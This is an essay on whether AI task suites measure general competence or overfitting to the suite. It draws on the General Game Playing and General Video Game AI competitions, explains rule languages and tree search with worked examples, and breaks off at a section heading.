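# Do Broad Task Suites Show General Competence or Overfitting to the Suite? Evidence from Game-Playing Competitions and AI Evaluations

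## What a broad suite is meant to show, and how it can mislead

A task suite is a collection of tasks on which researchers test an AI system, combining the scores into one result. The tasks may be video games, exam questions, programming problems or staged situations that probe for bad behavior. Some suites are fixed lists, while for others the organizers draw a fresh sample each time. People build broad suites to support the inference that a system that did well on many varied tasks will do well on others. People make the same inference about each other, since someone who quickly picked up chess, cooking and Portuguese will probably manage bookkeeping. Whether it also holds for machines is an empirical question. The answer depends mainly on what the developers knew about the test and how far the test tasks differed from the practice tasks, and a headline score includes neither.

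### From single games to many

By the 2010s, researchers were running recurring single-game AI contests in StarCraft, Super Mario Bros., Ms. Pac-Man and a car-racing simulator. In most of them, the winning entry got better every time. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, examined where the improvement came from. In the first years of the racing contest, the leading entries used evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best candidates, to train a neural network that kept the car on the track. Later, most of the best entries used hand-written rules to keep the car on the track and used learning only to pick up the track's shape. Togelius, who had helped to organize such contests, considered this to be clever engineering but thought it revealed very little about intelligence in general.

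Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues (2016) made the same complaint in *General Video Game AI*, with a starker example. A world-champion StarCraft program cannot play Pac-Man at all, because its makers filled it with rules of thumb that apply only to StarCraft. A person who had mastered StarCraft, a complex war game, would need perhaps a minute to get going in Pac-Man, a chase through a maze.

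Togelius started from a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who treat intelligence as, roughly, an agent's average performance on all possible problems. Nobody can run infinitely many tests, but one might test on a sizable number of diverse problems, such as a few dozen video games. Every broad suite uses a sample in place of a population in this way, so the items have to represent the population, and the test-taker must not have prepared for those particular items. Togelius saw the second condition fail in the best-known suite of the time, a set of games for the Atari 2600 console. The games were finite in number and open to everyone, so developers could tune a whole system to them. His solution was to test on games that only the organizers had seen.

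### How new is a new task?

Many game-playing systems learn by reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward, such as points in a game. The environment then moves to its next state. Over many rounds, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that much research in the field evaluated a policy on exactly the environment where it had trained. Elsewhere in machine learning, keeping training and test data separate is standard.

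Tests can differ from training to three degrees. They can reuse the training tasks exactly, including the layout of each level. They can use new levels, which change the layout but keep the same rules and goal. Or they can use new games with unfamiliar rules or goals.

It can be hard to tell a new level from a new game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) suggested asking whether the simplest program that plays the original game optimally would also play the variant optimally. A program that plans routes through any maze would still work if Pac-Man's walls moved, but not if Pac-Man had to catch the ghosts at all times and avoid the dots. New games also differ in how new they are. In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) separate "near" variations, such as fan-made Mario levels or chess with a shuffled starting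 row, from "far" games, such as Pac-Man for an agent that has only played Mario.

An invented example shows how much the choice of test tasks matters. Suppose an agent trains on fixed levels of fifty arcade games and wins 90% of its attempts on them. Its developers then test it at each degree of novelty on held-out tasks, which neither they nor the agent could see beforehand. The generalization gap is the agent's score on the training tasks minus its score on the held-out tasks.

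| Test | Score | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks again | 90% | 90 − 90 = 0 points |
| New levels of the fifty games | 70% | 90 − 70 = 20 points |
| New games | 20% | 90 − 20 = 70 points |

The zero in the top row is uninformative because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, the gap is always zero when the test environments are identical to the training ones. A press release could truthfully report "90% across fifty games", and a reader would probably conclude that the agent is a versatile player, but the 20% is the relevant figure for judging that.

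The gap between training and test scores can also mislead. An agent that presses buttons at random might win 5% everywhere, and its gap of zero would not show that it generalizes well. The gap also grows when the new games are harder. If even an agent trained directly on them wins only 40%, then 50 points of the 70-point gap come from the harder games, and only 20 from the original agent's failure to carry its skill over. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking first at the test score in a well-described setting and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to choose between two algorithms with similar test scores.

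### A general method or a general agent

A score of "90% across fifty games" is also ambiguous about what was tested. It could describe one trained agent that plays all fifty games, or fifty specialists produced by running the same training recipe separately on each game, each unable to play the others. In the second case, the recipe is a general method because it works when rerun on each task. A general agent is a single trained system that can handle tasks it wasn't trained on.

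The two claims need different tests. Developers test a method by rerunning it on a new game with the same settings and the usual amount of practice, whereas they test an agent by having it play the new game without further training. The invented agent that wins 20% of new games could still have come from a method that would reach 90% on every one of them after retraining.

Samothrakis and colleagues criticize the whole tradition of general game playing for this ambiguity. They argue that its agents are at best "adapted to a specific game, not adaptive to wider environments", which may help algorithm development but does very little for general intelligence. That seems to undervalue the methods a little. A method that needs no redesign from task to task is valuable wherever practice is easy and mistakes do no harm, though it is much less useful to a machine that has to get an unfamiliar situation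 right the first time.

### Two routes to overfitting

Suite-specific overfitting means gains on a suite that do not carry over to comparable tasks outside it. The system can memorize solutions, such as the exact sequence of jumps that clears a level, but testing it on new levels quickly reveals this. Developers can also cause overfitting by repeatedly adjusting the design based on the suite's scores, perhaps for years, until the network size and reward scaling suit those fifty games in particular. The agent may then benefit from what its developers learned about the suite, even if it starts each game with a blank memory.

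In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues analyze how developers can overfit agents to an evaluation. They model testing as an interaction between a designer, who builds an agent, and an evaluator, who scores it, and they assume that the designer wants the best score even at the expense of generality. They write that such bias is usually unintentional, but a test that withstands a selfish designer also spares honest designers from worrying about their own bias.

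In their terms, an algorithm overfits an evaluation when it does well there but not on the target distribution, the range of conditions the test is meant to represent. Data overfitting means that what the agent has learned fits one data set too closely, while environment overfitting means that the learning algorithm itself fits one environment too closely. Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. Anyone can "win" it by submitting a program that already contains the best policy, which will beat every competitor that has to learn. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to the problem because its simulators are public. Designers can generate unlimited data and try unlimited designs, so little about the environment remains uncertain by the time of the test.

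Specialization is a fault only when it makes an algorithm worse at the tasks it is meant for. Whiteson and colleagues call this overfitting, where an algorithm is tailored to the test and does worse on the target distribution as a result. They distinguish it from fitting, where an algorithm is tailored to the target distribution and does worse only outside it. By these definitions, a helicopter controller is overfitted if it can hover only in the wind speeds used in the test, but not if it simply can't play chess.

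Whiteson and colleagues propose replacing the single environment with a probability distribution over a set of environments, and drawing a new environment for every trial. In the open version, designers know the distribution and may practice on as many draws as they like, but they don't know which draws the test will contain. This protects against tuning to any one environment, but it doesn't help if the distribution is a poor match for reality. That could well happen with a helicopter, because nobody knows what weather it will fly in. In the secret version, the evaluator hides the distribution and gives designers a fixed handful of practice environments. This protects better, but it needs a trusted third party, and the distribution is hard to keep secret for longer than a single competition. They also describe a variant that draws the distribution itself at random, which needs no secrecy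 but could require too many trials to be practical.

The researchers tried the open approach on disguised versions of Mountain Car and two similar exercises, randomly shifting, stretching and distorting the agent's measurements. One family of agents adapted to whatever range of measurements it met. Another used a single fixed range, wide enough for every case, and a "cheater" family received the true range each time. For each family, the researchers tried 3,024 configurations on 25 environments and tested the best one on 100 others. The adaptive agents clearly beat the fixed ones and roughly matched the cheaters. With only one environment, the designer would have looked up the range, and adaptability would have given no advantage. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the distribution of environments to favor adaptation, so the experiment shows that varied environments can reveal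 adaptability, but not how much published progress was overfitting.

The problem has persisted since the simulators of 2011. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report on a benchmark of unfamiliar games, distinguishes "task-specific" overfitting to the benchmark's public games from "domain-specific" overfitting to games of that kind.

### Buying skill

Chollet extended the argument from the design of tests to what skill can establish at all. He argues that developers can give a system skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge or by supplying training data. IBM's engineers built their understanding of chess into Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the machine nor that understanding extended beyond similar board games. To illustrate the use of training data, Chollet imagines a lookup table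 that stores situations with good responses and meets each new situation with the response to the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, it could "solve" any video game, but it would have almost no ability to handle anything else.

Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the team game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public being able to play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to win. Skill at chess is decent evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it, but a machine may have acquired the skill another way. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to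 it.

Whose experience counts? System-centric generalization, in Chollet's terms, is success in situations new to the system. Developer-aware generalization is success in situations new to the system and its developers alike, and only this stricter notion takes account of knowledge that developers built in. He also ranks generalization by reach:

- None: a program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possibility, and so never faces anything uncertain.
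- Local: new examples from a familiar source, such as unseen photographs for a program that tells cats from dogs.
- Broad: a whole category of tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
- Extreme: entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before.

New levels of a known game test local generalization on this scale, even when a program can generate unlimited levels. Chollet was equally critical of suites of many known tasks. Developers can prepare for each task, so a larger suite still measures skill.

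Even if Chollet's argument is right, breadth may still be some evidence of generality. He proves that a system can score high without being general, but leaves open how often this happens. Training or engineering a system to do well on specific tasks also takes effort, and it takes more as the number of dissimilar tasks grows. Chollet relies on this when he defends his own test, a set of visual puzzles called ARC. He writes that having hundreds of unique tasks with little overlap makes it less likely that hand-coding a solution to each would be a practical shortcut. But breadth only protects against such shortcuts to the extent that they take a lot of effort, and easily available training data reduces that effort.

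### General over which tasks?

Even a perfectly secret test does not settle what "general" refers to. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems it loses on another. For example, an agent might see whether a lamp is on or off at two moments and have to predict the third. The eight possible sequences form four pairs that begin the same way and end differently, and the agent's prediction is right for only one sequence in each pair. Any rule therefore succeeds on exactly four of the eight, and "expect no change" is a good rule only where lamps tend to stay as they are.

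No agent, then, is best on every possible task, and a claim of generality has to name the population of tasks it covers. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) states formally that any claim of general learning presupposes some distribution of tasks, stated or not. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed general intelligence as an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains are extremely general, since in principle such a system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. But according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis also granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree around the tasks it is learning, a concession that matters more for reading a benchmark score than the dispute itself. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder,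 Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, answers that all systems are finite.

Some critics conclude that benchmarks of general ability are a mistake altogether. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that no "general" benchmark exists, because all data is limited and designed by someone, and that presenting a single data set as general is deceptive. This argument counts against claims with no stated limits, but much less against a claim such as "this agent can learn most two-dimensional arcade games within an hour". That claim specifies which games it covers, and results on a sample of unseen games could refute it if the sample were large enough to support a statistical conclusion.

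The theorem also does not make broad competence impossible, because it averages over every conceivable problem with equal weight, including patternless ones that nobody will ever face. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) observes that it is unsurprising for some systems to do well across games in general, because people invented games for players with limited resources. The same paper counts a pocket calculator as general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display, but would not count a calculator that could multiply only even numbers.

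## The General Game Playing competition: new rules handed over at the start

Togelius proposed testing programs on games that only the organizers had seen. A yearly contest for board games and puzzles had worked roughly that way since 2005. Genesereth and Björnsson review its first eight years in *The International General Game Playing Competition* (2013). Teams enter finished programs, which receive a game's rules only just before a match and then play without human help. Their makers therefore cannot write tactics for that particular game in advance.

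A start clock limits how long a program may study the rules, and a play clock limits each move. According to *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (Stephenson, Piette and colleagues, 2019), programs often get 30 to 120 seconds to study the rules and typically 5 to 30 seconds per move. Ten to fifteen teams enter each year. The preliminary round includes single-player puzzles and games for two or more players, and the best eight programs advance to a playoff of two-player games. The organizers, a group at Stanford University, like to use variations of familiar games, such as checkers on a cylinder or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once.

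### Rules written as logic

The organizers write each game in the Game Description Language (GDL), which states rules as facts and if-then sentences. These lines come from a simplified description of tic-tac-toe:

```
(role cross)
(init (cell 1 1 blank))
(<= (legal ?p (mark ?row ?col))
    (true (cell ?row ?col blank))
    (true (turn ?p)))
(<= (next (cell ?row ?col x))
    (does cross (mark ?row ?col)))
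(<= (goal cross 100) (line x))
(<= terminal (line x))
```

The `role` line names a player, and the `init` line states that one corner square starts blank. The arrow means "if", and words with a question mark are variables. The `legal` rule lets a player mark a square if it is blank and it is that player's turn. The `next` rule puts an x in a square after cross marks it. The `goal` rule gives cross 100 points, the maximum, for a line of x's, and the `terminal` rule ends the game at that point. Further rules define a line and cover the other player, draws and untouched squares. The full description of tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines, and that of chess takes several hundred.

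In competition the organizers also scramble every word except the keywords, as Björnsson and Finnsson (2009) explain in *CADIAPLAYER*. The `legal` rule might arrive like this:

```
(<= (legal ?a (grul ?b ?c))
    (true (vep ?b ?c zin))
    (true (mok ?a)))
```

Few people would recognize tic-tac-toe in that, and a program can't recognize chess by its name and load a library of chess openings. The language also has no built-in notion of a board or a piece. But the rules fully specify how the game works, so a program can derive every legal move and exactly what state it leads to. In effect, the program receives a forward model, a simulator that predicts the result of an action.

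### Evaluation functions built on the spot

Traditional chess programs look some moves ahead and score the positions they reach with an evaluation function, which their programmers may have refined for years. The contest's first winners kept this design, but their programs built the function themselves in minutes.

Cluneplayer, the 2005 champion, picked out quantities mentioned in the rules, such as the number of black kings, and measured them in positions from randomly played games. *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2007) describes a filter that kept only quantities that change gradually from one position to the next. The program used these to estimate the likely payoff, which side had more moves available, and how close the game was to ending. In cylinder checkers, where the aim is to finish with more pieces, it estimated the payoff as 50 points plus 10 for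 each piece of its lead. Given the rules of chess and two hours, it produced a function that valued queens most, then rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, the same order human players use.

The method could also go badly wrong. The last game of the 2006 final was a form of checkers in which players must capture when they can. Cluneplayer gave a lot of weight to restricting its opponent's moves, and the best way it found to do this was to give away its own pieces.

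That year's champion, Fluxplayer, scored positions by how nearly they met the winning conditions in the game's rules. Schiffel and Thielscher (2007), in *Fluxplayer*, used fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, so a position that met three of four winning conditions scored higher than one that met a single condition. They examined more than 400 matches from the 2006 competition and found that Fluxplayer beat its own average in games with concrete goals or partial credit. It did poorly where the winning conditions looked the same in every position at a given search depth, because its scores could not distinguish between those positions.

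### How CadiaPlayer chose its moves

CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, managed without an evaluation function. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many complete games from the current position and averaging the results. Even random play is informative, because the side with the better position tends to win more often. Each simulation goes through four steps:

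1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a tree of positions that it has already stored, choosing each move by a formula called UCT (Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees).
2. When it leaves the stored tree, it plays random moves for all sides until the game ends.
3. It reads the final scores, from 0 to 100, off the `goal` rules.
4. It adds the first new position to the tree and updates the averages of the moves it played.

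The UCT formula gives every available move a score, and the simulation plays the move with the highest:

score = Q(s, a) + C × √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here s is the position, a is the move, and Q(s, a) is the average result of playing a in s. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through s, N(s, a) is the number of those that played a there, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant C, which is 40 in CadiaPlayer, sets how strongly the program favors moves it has seldom tried. The program plays untried moves before any others.

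Suppose that after 100 simulations from a position, move A has averaged 60 points over 80 tries and move B has averaged 55 points over 20. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.605.

- Move A: 60 + 40 × √(4.605 / 80) = 60 + 9.6 = 69.6
- Move B: 55 + 40 × √(4.605 / 20) = 55 + 19.2 = 74.2

The program tries B next, despite its lower average, because an average from 20 tries is less certain than one from 80. If the next two simulations of B both score 0, its average drops to 50 and its score to 68.3, and the program goes back to A. When time runs out, the program ignores the bonus and plays the move with the highest average. CadiaPlayer keeps a separate tree for each opponent, since opponents in these games may have goals that are not simply the opposite of its own.

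### Results across different games

CadiaPlayer entered for the first time in 2007. The preliminaries covered more than 40 games, and in their second half, which used somewhat more complex games, it took over 85% of the available points. No close competitor reached 70%. A page by CADIA, the laboratory that built the program, gives its later results, including the bad ones:

| Year | Champion | CadiaPlayer's result |
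|---|---|---|
| 2007 | CadiaPlayer | First in preliminaries and finals |
| 2008 | CadiaPlayer | First in preliminaries and finals |
| 2009 | Ary | First in preliminaries, missed the last four on a tie-break |
| 2010 | Ary | Third |
| 2011 | TurboTurtle | Second |
| 2012 | CadiaPlayer | First |

The preliminaries are better evidence of a player's skill than the championship titles. Finnsson and Björnsson (2008), in *Simulation-Based Approach to General Game Playing*, concede that a knockout final with a handful of games is a poor way to find the best player, and that luck played some part in their own victory. But their first place in three successive preliminaries would be hard to attribute to luck.

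Other teams soon adopted the technique. The University of New South Wales lists TurboTurtle as champion again in 2013 and Sancho in 2014. Every champion from 2007 until WoodStock used some version of UCT. WoodStock relied on constraint satisfaction, which searches for choices that meet a set of logical conditions.

The organizers also staged demonstration matches between the champion program and a person. The human won the first match, and the computer won all the others through 2012, when CadiaPlayer defeated Chris Welty. An exhibition against one person is weak evidence of human-level play.

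### Where simulation was weak

Random simulations can overrate a move when the opponent has only one good reply. In Breakthrough, players race pawn-like pieces across a chessboard. CadiaPlayer overrated pushing an advanced piece to a square where the opponent could capture it. Every other reply lost by force, so the blunder led to wins in most random games. CadiaPlayer's developers noticed this during the 2007 competition. They had the program record each move's average result across all positions and favor moves with good averages in its simulations.

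The developers had changed their design after watching it play one of the contest's games, so comparing the new version with the old one is a small test of suite-specific overfitting. Björnsson and Finnsson found that, in 250-game matches against the old version, the new one won about 89% in Breakthrough, 76% in a hybrid of four board games and 59% in Othello. It was level in Connect-4 and Quarto and did not clearly lose in any of the eight games they tried, so a fix inspired by one game had helped in several others.

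Slow games were also difficult. In some chess-like games, both sides can shuffle pieces around for a long time, so each simulation takes longer and the program completes fewer of them. Stopping simulations early doesn't help much without an evaluation function to score the unfinished position. Finnsson and Björnsson later improved play in such games by guiding the simulations better.

The program's makers called UCT "helpless" in complex single-player puzzles with many possible states and few partial solutions to guide the search. The average result is also a poor guide in a puzzle, because no opponent can interfere and one good solution is enough. They therefore had the program record the best result found through each move and the full path to it. Across five puzzles that allowed partial credit, this raised its average score from 62 to 74.

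The rule language also weakened play. *General Board Game Playing for Education and Research* (2019) points out that GDL has no built-in arithmetic or loops, which makes simulations slow. A game description may have to list as separate facts that 1 follows 0 and 2 follows 1. Speed matters a great deal to this type of program. In four games, a copy of CadiaPlayer with twice the thinking time won 63% to 78% of its matches against an otherwise identical copy. Stephenson and colleagues, who were developing a rival system, consider full chess unplayable in GDL because it requires too much computation.

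Standard GDL also excludes chance and hidden information. An extension, GDL-II, allows both, but its games are harder for programs to play. Ordinary simulation starts from the current position, which the program doesn't know in a game like Battleship. It has to consider the arrangements of ships that fit what it has seen and find a shot that works well across them. The first contest track for such games took place in Germany in 2011. CadiaPlayer won another in Sydney in December 2012, but against only two other teams, and the 2013 review still described the available players as rudimentary.

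### Learning each game from scratch

CadiaPlayer started its simulations from scratch in each game. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, instead trained at length by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves and predicted the result, a tree search improved on those suggestions, and the network learned from the improved choices and the final outcomes. But AlphaZero was built for two-player board games, and its developers designed a network for each one.

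*Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020) removed those restrictions. Its program converts the GDL rules into a logical circuit and feeds the circuit's values into a neural network. The program sets the network's size automatically and gives each player separate outputs. Goldwaser and Thielscher tuned the settings on one version of Connect-4, then trained the system separately on four games from past contests. In most tests, they compared it with a basic UCT player at two seconds a move.

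After about ten hours of training, the learner won 49 or 50 of every 50 games of Breakthrough on a small board, a better result than in Connect-4, the game used for tuning. In a three-player Pac-Man, it learned to play the ghosts very well but was much less convincing as Pac-Man. In Babel, where three players build a tower together, teams of learners never did better than teams of UCT players.

The Breakthrough result is probably less impressive than it looks, because the opponent lacked the improved simulations with which CadiaPlayer had scored about 89% against plain UCT in the full-sized game. The learner also needed hours, while Goldwaser and Thielscher give ten minutes of study as typical for the contest. They expect faster hardware and parallel computing to narrow the difference, and they argue that one contest's time limits should not define general game playing. That is reasonable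 if the aim is a general method, but to compete in the contest, the program would have had to learn the game before the start clock ran out.

### How much of the work do the rules do?

Samothrakis and colleagues object that if an agent receives a perfect model in advance, "a massive chunk of the problem is effectively solved by the model". This objection is particularly serious for CadiaPlayer, which works by repeatedly running the rules forward and could not complete a single simulation without exact rules. The contest left out much of what makes an unfamiliar situation hard for a person or a robot, such as finding out what actions do and what counts as success.

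A program given the exact rules of a game still has to work out how to win. Björnsson and Finnsson matched CadiaPlayer against a simpler player that had the same rules and the same ten seconds a move, but chose all its simulated moves at random and kept no search tree. The simpler player won 7% to 23% of the points, depending on the game. CadiaPlayer's rivals in 2007 also had the same rules, and finished well behind. People learn the rules of a board game before they play it too, and we don't dismiss their skill at a new game because of it.

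The games were held out from both the programs and their developers, who did not know which ones would come up. CadiaPlayer was a single finished program that its makers did not retrain for each game. In Chollet's terms this was developer-aware generalization, and it counts against the claim that the winners of broad suites fail on new games.

However, this generalization was within a narrow range of games. Most were variants of familiar board games and puzzles, and developers knew that every game in the main contest would be finite, involve no chance and hide nothing from the players. By 2013, the technology had found little use outside general game playing. Genesereth and Björnsson already had harder versions in mind, in which a program would have to work out the rules from example games, or would start with only sensors, controls and a meter showing its performance. The General Video Game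 AI competition, which began in 2014, moved partway toward these versions by withholding the written rules, though its planning tracks still supplied a simulator.

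## The General Video Game AI competition: hidden games, known framework

The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition tests programs on two-dimensional arcade games that the programs' developers have never seen. Its five organizers, including Togelius, also designed the games for the first round in 2014. Programs have about 40 milliseconds to choose each move, whereas those in the board-game contest had several seconds.

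### Arcade games in a few lines

The organizers write each game in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which describes a game as a set of objects and what happens when two of them collide. A simplified game about fetching a key and opening a door could look like this:

```
SpriteSet
    door    > Immovable
    key     > Immovable
    monster > RandomNPC
    avatar  > MovingAvatar
        nokey   >
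        withkey >
LevelMapping
    D > door
    K > key
    M > monster
    A > nokey
InteractionSet
    nokey door     > stepBack
    nokey key      > transformTo stype=withkey
    door withkey   > killSprite scoreChange=10
    avatar monster > killSprite
TerminationSet
    SpriteCounter stype=door   limit=0 win=True
    SpriteCounter stype=avatar limit=0 win=False
```

`SpriteSet` lists the kinds of object, including the avatar, which the player controls. `LevelMapping` gives each kind a letter, so a level is a grid of characters in a text file. The first object on each line of `InteractionSet` is the one that changes. An avatar without the key bounces off the door, and an avatar that touches the key turns into one that carries it. When the key-carrier reaches the door, the door disappears and the player gets ten points. `TerminationSet` ends the game with a win when no door is left and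 with a loss when no avatar is left.

VGDL can approximate Space Invaders, Pac-Man, Zelda and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Almost everything in these games happens because two objects touch, and every entrant knows that.

### What the entries knew

Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues describe the rules of the first round in *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*. An entry never receives the game's description. At each step it receives the score, the elapsed time, the available actions and the position of every object. The actions are at most four directions and "use", whose effect, such as firing a weapon, depends on the game. Objects appear as numbered types, but the framework also sorts them into categories such as characters, collectable items and doors, and it logs the avatar's collisions.

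The entry also gets a forward model, which lets it copy the current game, try an action in the copy and see one possible result. Many of the games involve chance, so the real result may differ. A program that doesn't know whether a monster is deadly can walk into it in simulation and find out. Almost all successful entries simulate hundreds or thousands of states before each move. An entry that takes slightly too long does nothing that turn, and one that takes more than 50 milliseconds forfeits that play of the game.

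The 2014 round used 30 games with five levels each, in three sets of ten:

- **Public games** came with the software, and developers could practice on them freely.
- **Validation games** stayed on the contest's server. Developers could submit an entry and see its results, but they couldn't see the games.
- **Test games** decided the contest. Developers could neither see them nor run anything on them before the deadline.

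The validation games could not also decide the contest, because developers could tune their entries to the scores without ever seeing the games.

In a later survey of the contest, Perez-Liebana and colleagues explain that every event needs new games because developers could tailor their entries to old ones. The organizers planned to reuse the 2014 test games as the next edition's validation games. *The 2016 Two-Player GVGAI Competition* (Gaina, Couëtoux and colleagues, 2017) describes the same rotation in a two-player version, where the first round's validation games became practice material for the second.

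The test games were only partly new. Perez and colleagues sorted the 30 games by hand into three sets with a similar mix of scoring systems, characters and ways to end the game. They wanted developers to have already met every feature of the test games in one of the other two sets.

### Results in 2014 and later

The contest ranks entries separately on each game, by wins first, then by score, then by time. The top ten on each game get 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, as in Formula 1 racing, and the highest total wins. This table gives the rank and win rate of selected entries in 2014:

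| Entry | Public games | Validation games | Test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 1st, 80% | 1st, 48% | 1st, 51% |
| JinJerry | 2nd, 66% | 2nd, 28% | 2nd, 43% |
| Sample tree search | 3rd, 54% | 3rd, 22% | 3rd, 32% |
| MnMCTS | 4th, 50% | 4th, 24% | 11th, 22% |
| Normal MCTS | 8th, 36% | 16th, 12% | 5th, 20% |
| LCU 14 | 10th, 26% | 15th, 10% | 18th, 11% |
| levis501 | 13th, 20% | 6th, 16% | 17th, 10% |
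| culim | 16th, 18% | 7th, 12% | 6th, 25% |
| Random moves | 17th, 10% | 13th, 8% | 14th, 16% |

The top three finished in the same order on all three sets, so for them the public ranking was a good guide to the secret one. However, their public win rates did not predict their test win rates well. The winner, OLETS, won 80% of its public games but only 51% of its test games (256 of 500).

Overfitting to the public games may be one reason for this 29-point gap, but the sample tree search makes it less likely to be the main one. That program, which the organizers supplied as a starting point, evaluated positions only by the score and by whether the game was won or lost. This left little to tune to particular games, yet its win rate still fell by 22 points. The test games were probably harder for this kind of search. The public figures also rest on only 50 plays per entry, so they could easily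 be off by several points.

LCU 14 is a much clearer case of suite-specific overfitting. It was a list of rules about nearby objects, and its developer had built in knowledge of some of the public games. On those games it won 26% of the time, against 10% for a program that pressed buttons at random. On the test games it won 11% of the time, and the random program won 16%.

Using the public games did not always lead to this. Jerry Lee, who wrote JinJerry, drew general principles from them, such as moving toward items and unexplored areas, and tuned the program's scoring weights by trial and error on the same games. JinJerry kept second place, and its win rate fell by 23 points, about as much as the sample program's. Lee's principles were about features shared by all three sets, whereas some of LCU 14's knowledge was about single games.

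culim rose from 16th on the public games to 6th on the test games. It learned the value of actions while it played. Its developer, Chong-U Lim, had tried saving what it learned on the public games and loading it later, but gave this up, partly because the files took too long to load and partly because each applied to a single level and might not have generalized. The changes of rank in the middle of the table are less informative than they look, since on the test set only 21 points separated 6th place from 12th.

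The winner, Adrien Couëtoux's OLETS, got its advantage from a general technique related to the Monte Carlo tree search that CadiaPlayer used. The sample tree search stored game states in its tree. In games with random events, if a monster happened to step left in one simulation, the program went on planning as though it always would. OLETS stored only sequences of actions and simulated them afresh each time, so its estimates averaged over different outcomes. It also gave weight to the best continuation of a move, not just the average one. According to *General Video Game Artificial Intelligence*, a book about the contest, an adapted version later won two editions of the two-player competition.

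OLETS still failed at games a child could win. In Camel Race, the player mostly has to hold down the right arrow until the camel reaches the finish. The reward comes too long after the moves that earn it for OLETS's search to reach, and OLETS earned no points. IdealStandard, an entry built around finding paths to doors and items, came first in Camel Race. It had the fourth-highest number of wins on the test set but finished 13th overall because its wins came from too few games.

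The 2015 edition had three rounds, each with its own validation and test games, and drew more than 70 submissions. Perez-Liebana and colleagues reported that the winners across both editions averaged about 50% wins. A year later, no entry had won more than 60% across the different sets of games. More thinking time would not have raised these win rates much, at least for tree search. The survey describes an experiment by Mark Nelson, who gave the sample program up to 30 times its usual thinking time and found only a marginal improvement, mostly from fewer losses rather than more wins.

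### Specialists and selectors

Entries with very different designs won the 2015 rounds, and each was good at different games. In *Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2016) studied this pattern by running 23 programs on 49 of the contest's games, 25 times each. They grouped the games by which programs won them and found four clusters. Almost every program could win the games in the first. Two others each favored particular kinds of search. The largest cluster, with 22 games, was hard for every program and included four games that none ever won: Digdug, RealSokoban, Superman and RealPortals. Even within a cluster, no program dominated. NovTea, the strongest program overall, was the best choice in only about a third of the games in the clusters it led.

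Bontrager and colleagues then built a program that picked one of two others to play each game. If the avatar had a "use" action and could die, the selector ran Couëtoux's program. Otherwise it ran NovTea. The selector won 695 of 1,225 plays (57%), compared with 637 (52%) for NovTea alone and 496 (40%) for Couëtoux's program alone. A selector that chose among simpler programs also beat the best of them, by 326 wins to 300.

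These gains may not carry over in full, because Bontrager and colleagues chose the rule partly from results on the same 49 games and report no test on others. A rule with two yes-or-no questions is too simple to overfit 49 games much, though. When they tried a larger set of rules to predict which performance cluster a game belonged to, it seemed to overfit the data, and they dropped it.

Several contest entries made a similar choice while playing. YOLOBOT, by Tobias Joppen and colleagues, repeats an action from the same state in the simulator and checks whether the results differ. If the results are the same, YOLOBOT treats the game as predictable and looks for a complete route to a promising object with best-first search, which explores the most promising options first. If the results differ, it uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search that handles unpredictable outcomes better. Return42,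 another winner in 2015, also checked whether the game involved chance and then chose between a path-planning algorithm and random walks.

YOLOBOT won four single-player rounds between 2015 and 2018, each on games its developers had not seen. Four wins are good evidence that its ability carried over to new games of this kind, though a single win could have been luck. Nobody retrained it for any game or told it which method to use, so it qualifies as a general agent within the contest.

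YOLOBOT's developers had still prepared for the framework. Checking whether a game involves chance takes a moment with a perfect simulator of the game, but might take a robot weeks. Both of YOLOBOT's search methods also need a simulator, and its list of possible targets relies on the framework's numbered object types. Its record therefore supports a claim like "YOLOBOT can play many VGDL games when it has a simulator". That is real competence across a large family of games, but it does not show whether YOLOBOT could play games outside that family.

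### Changing what developers took for granted

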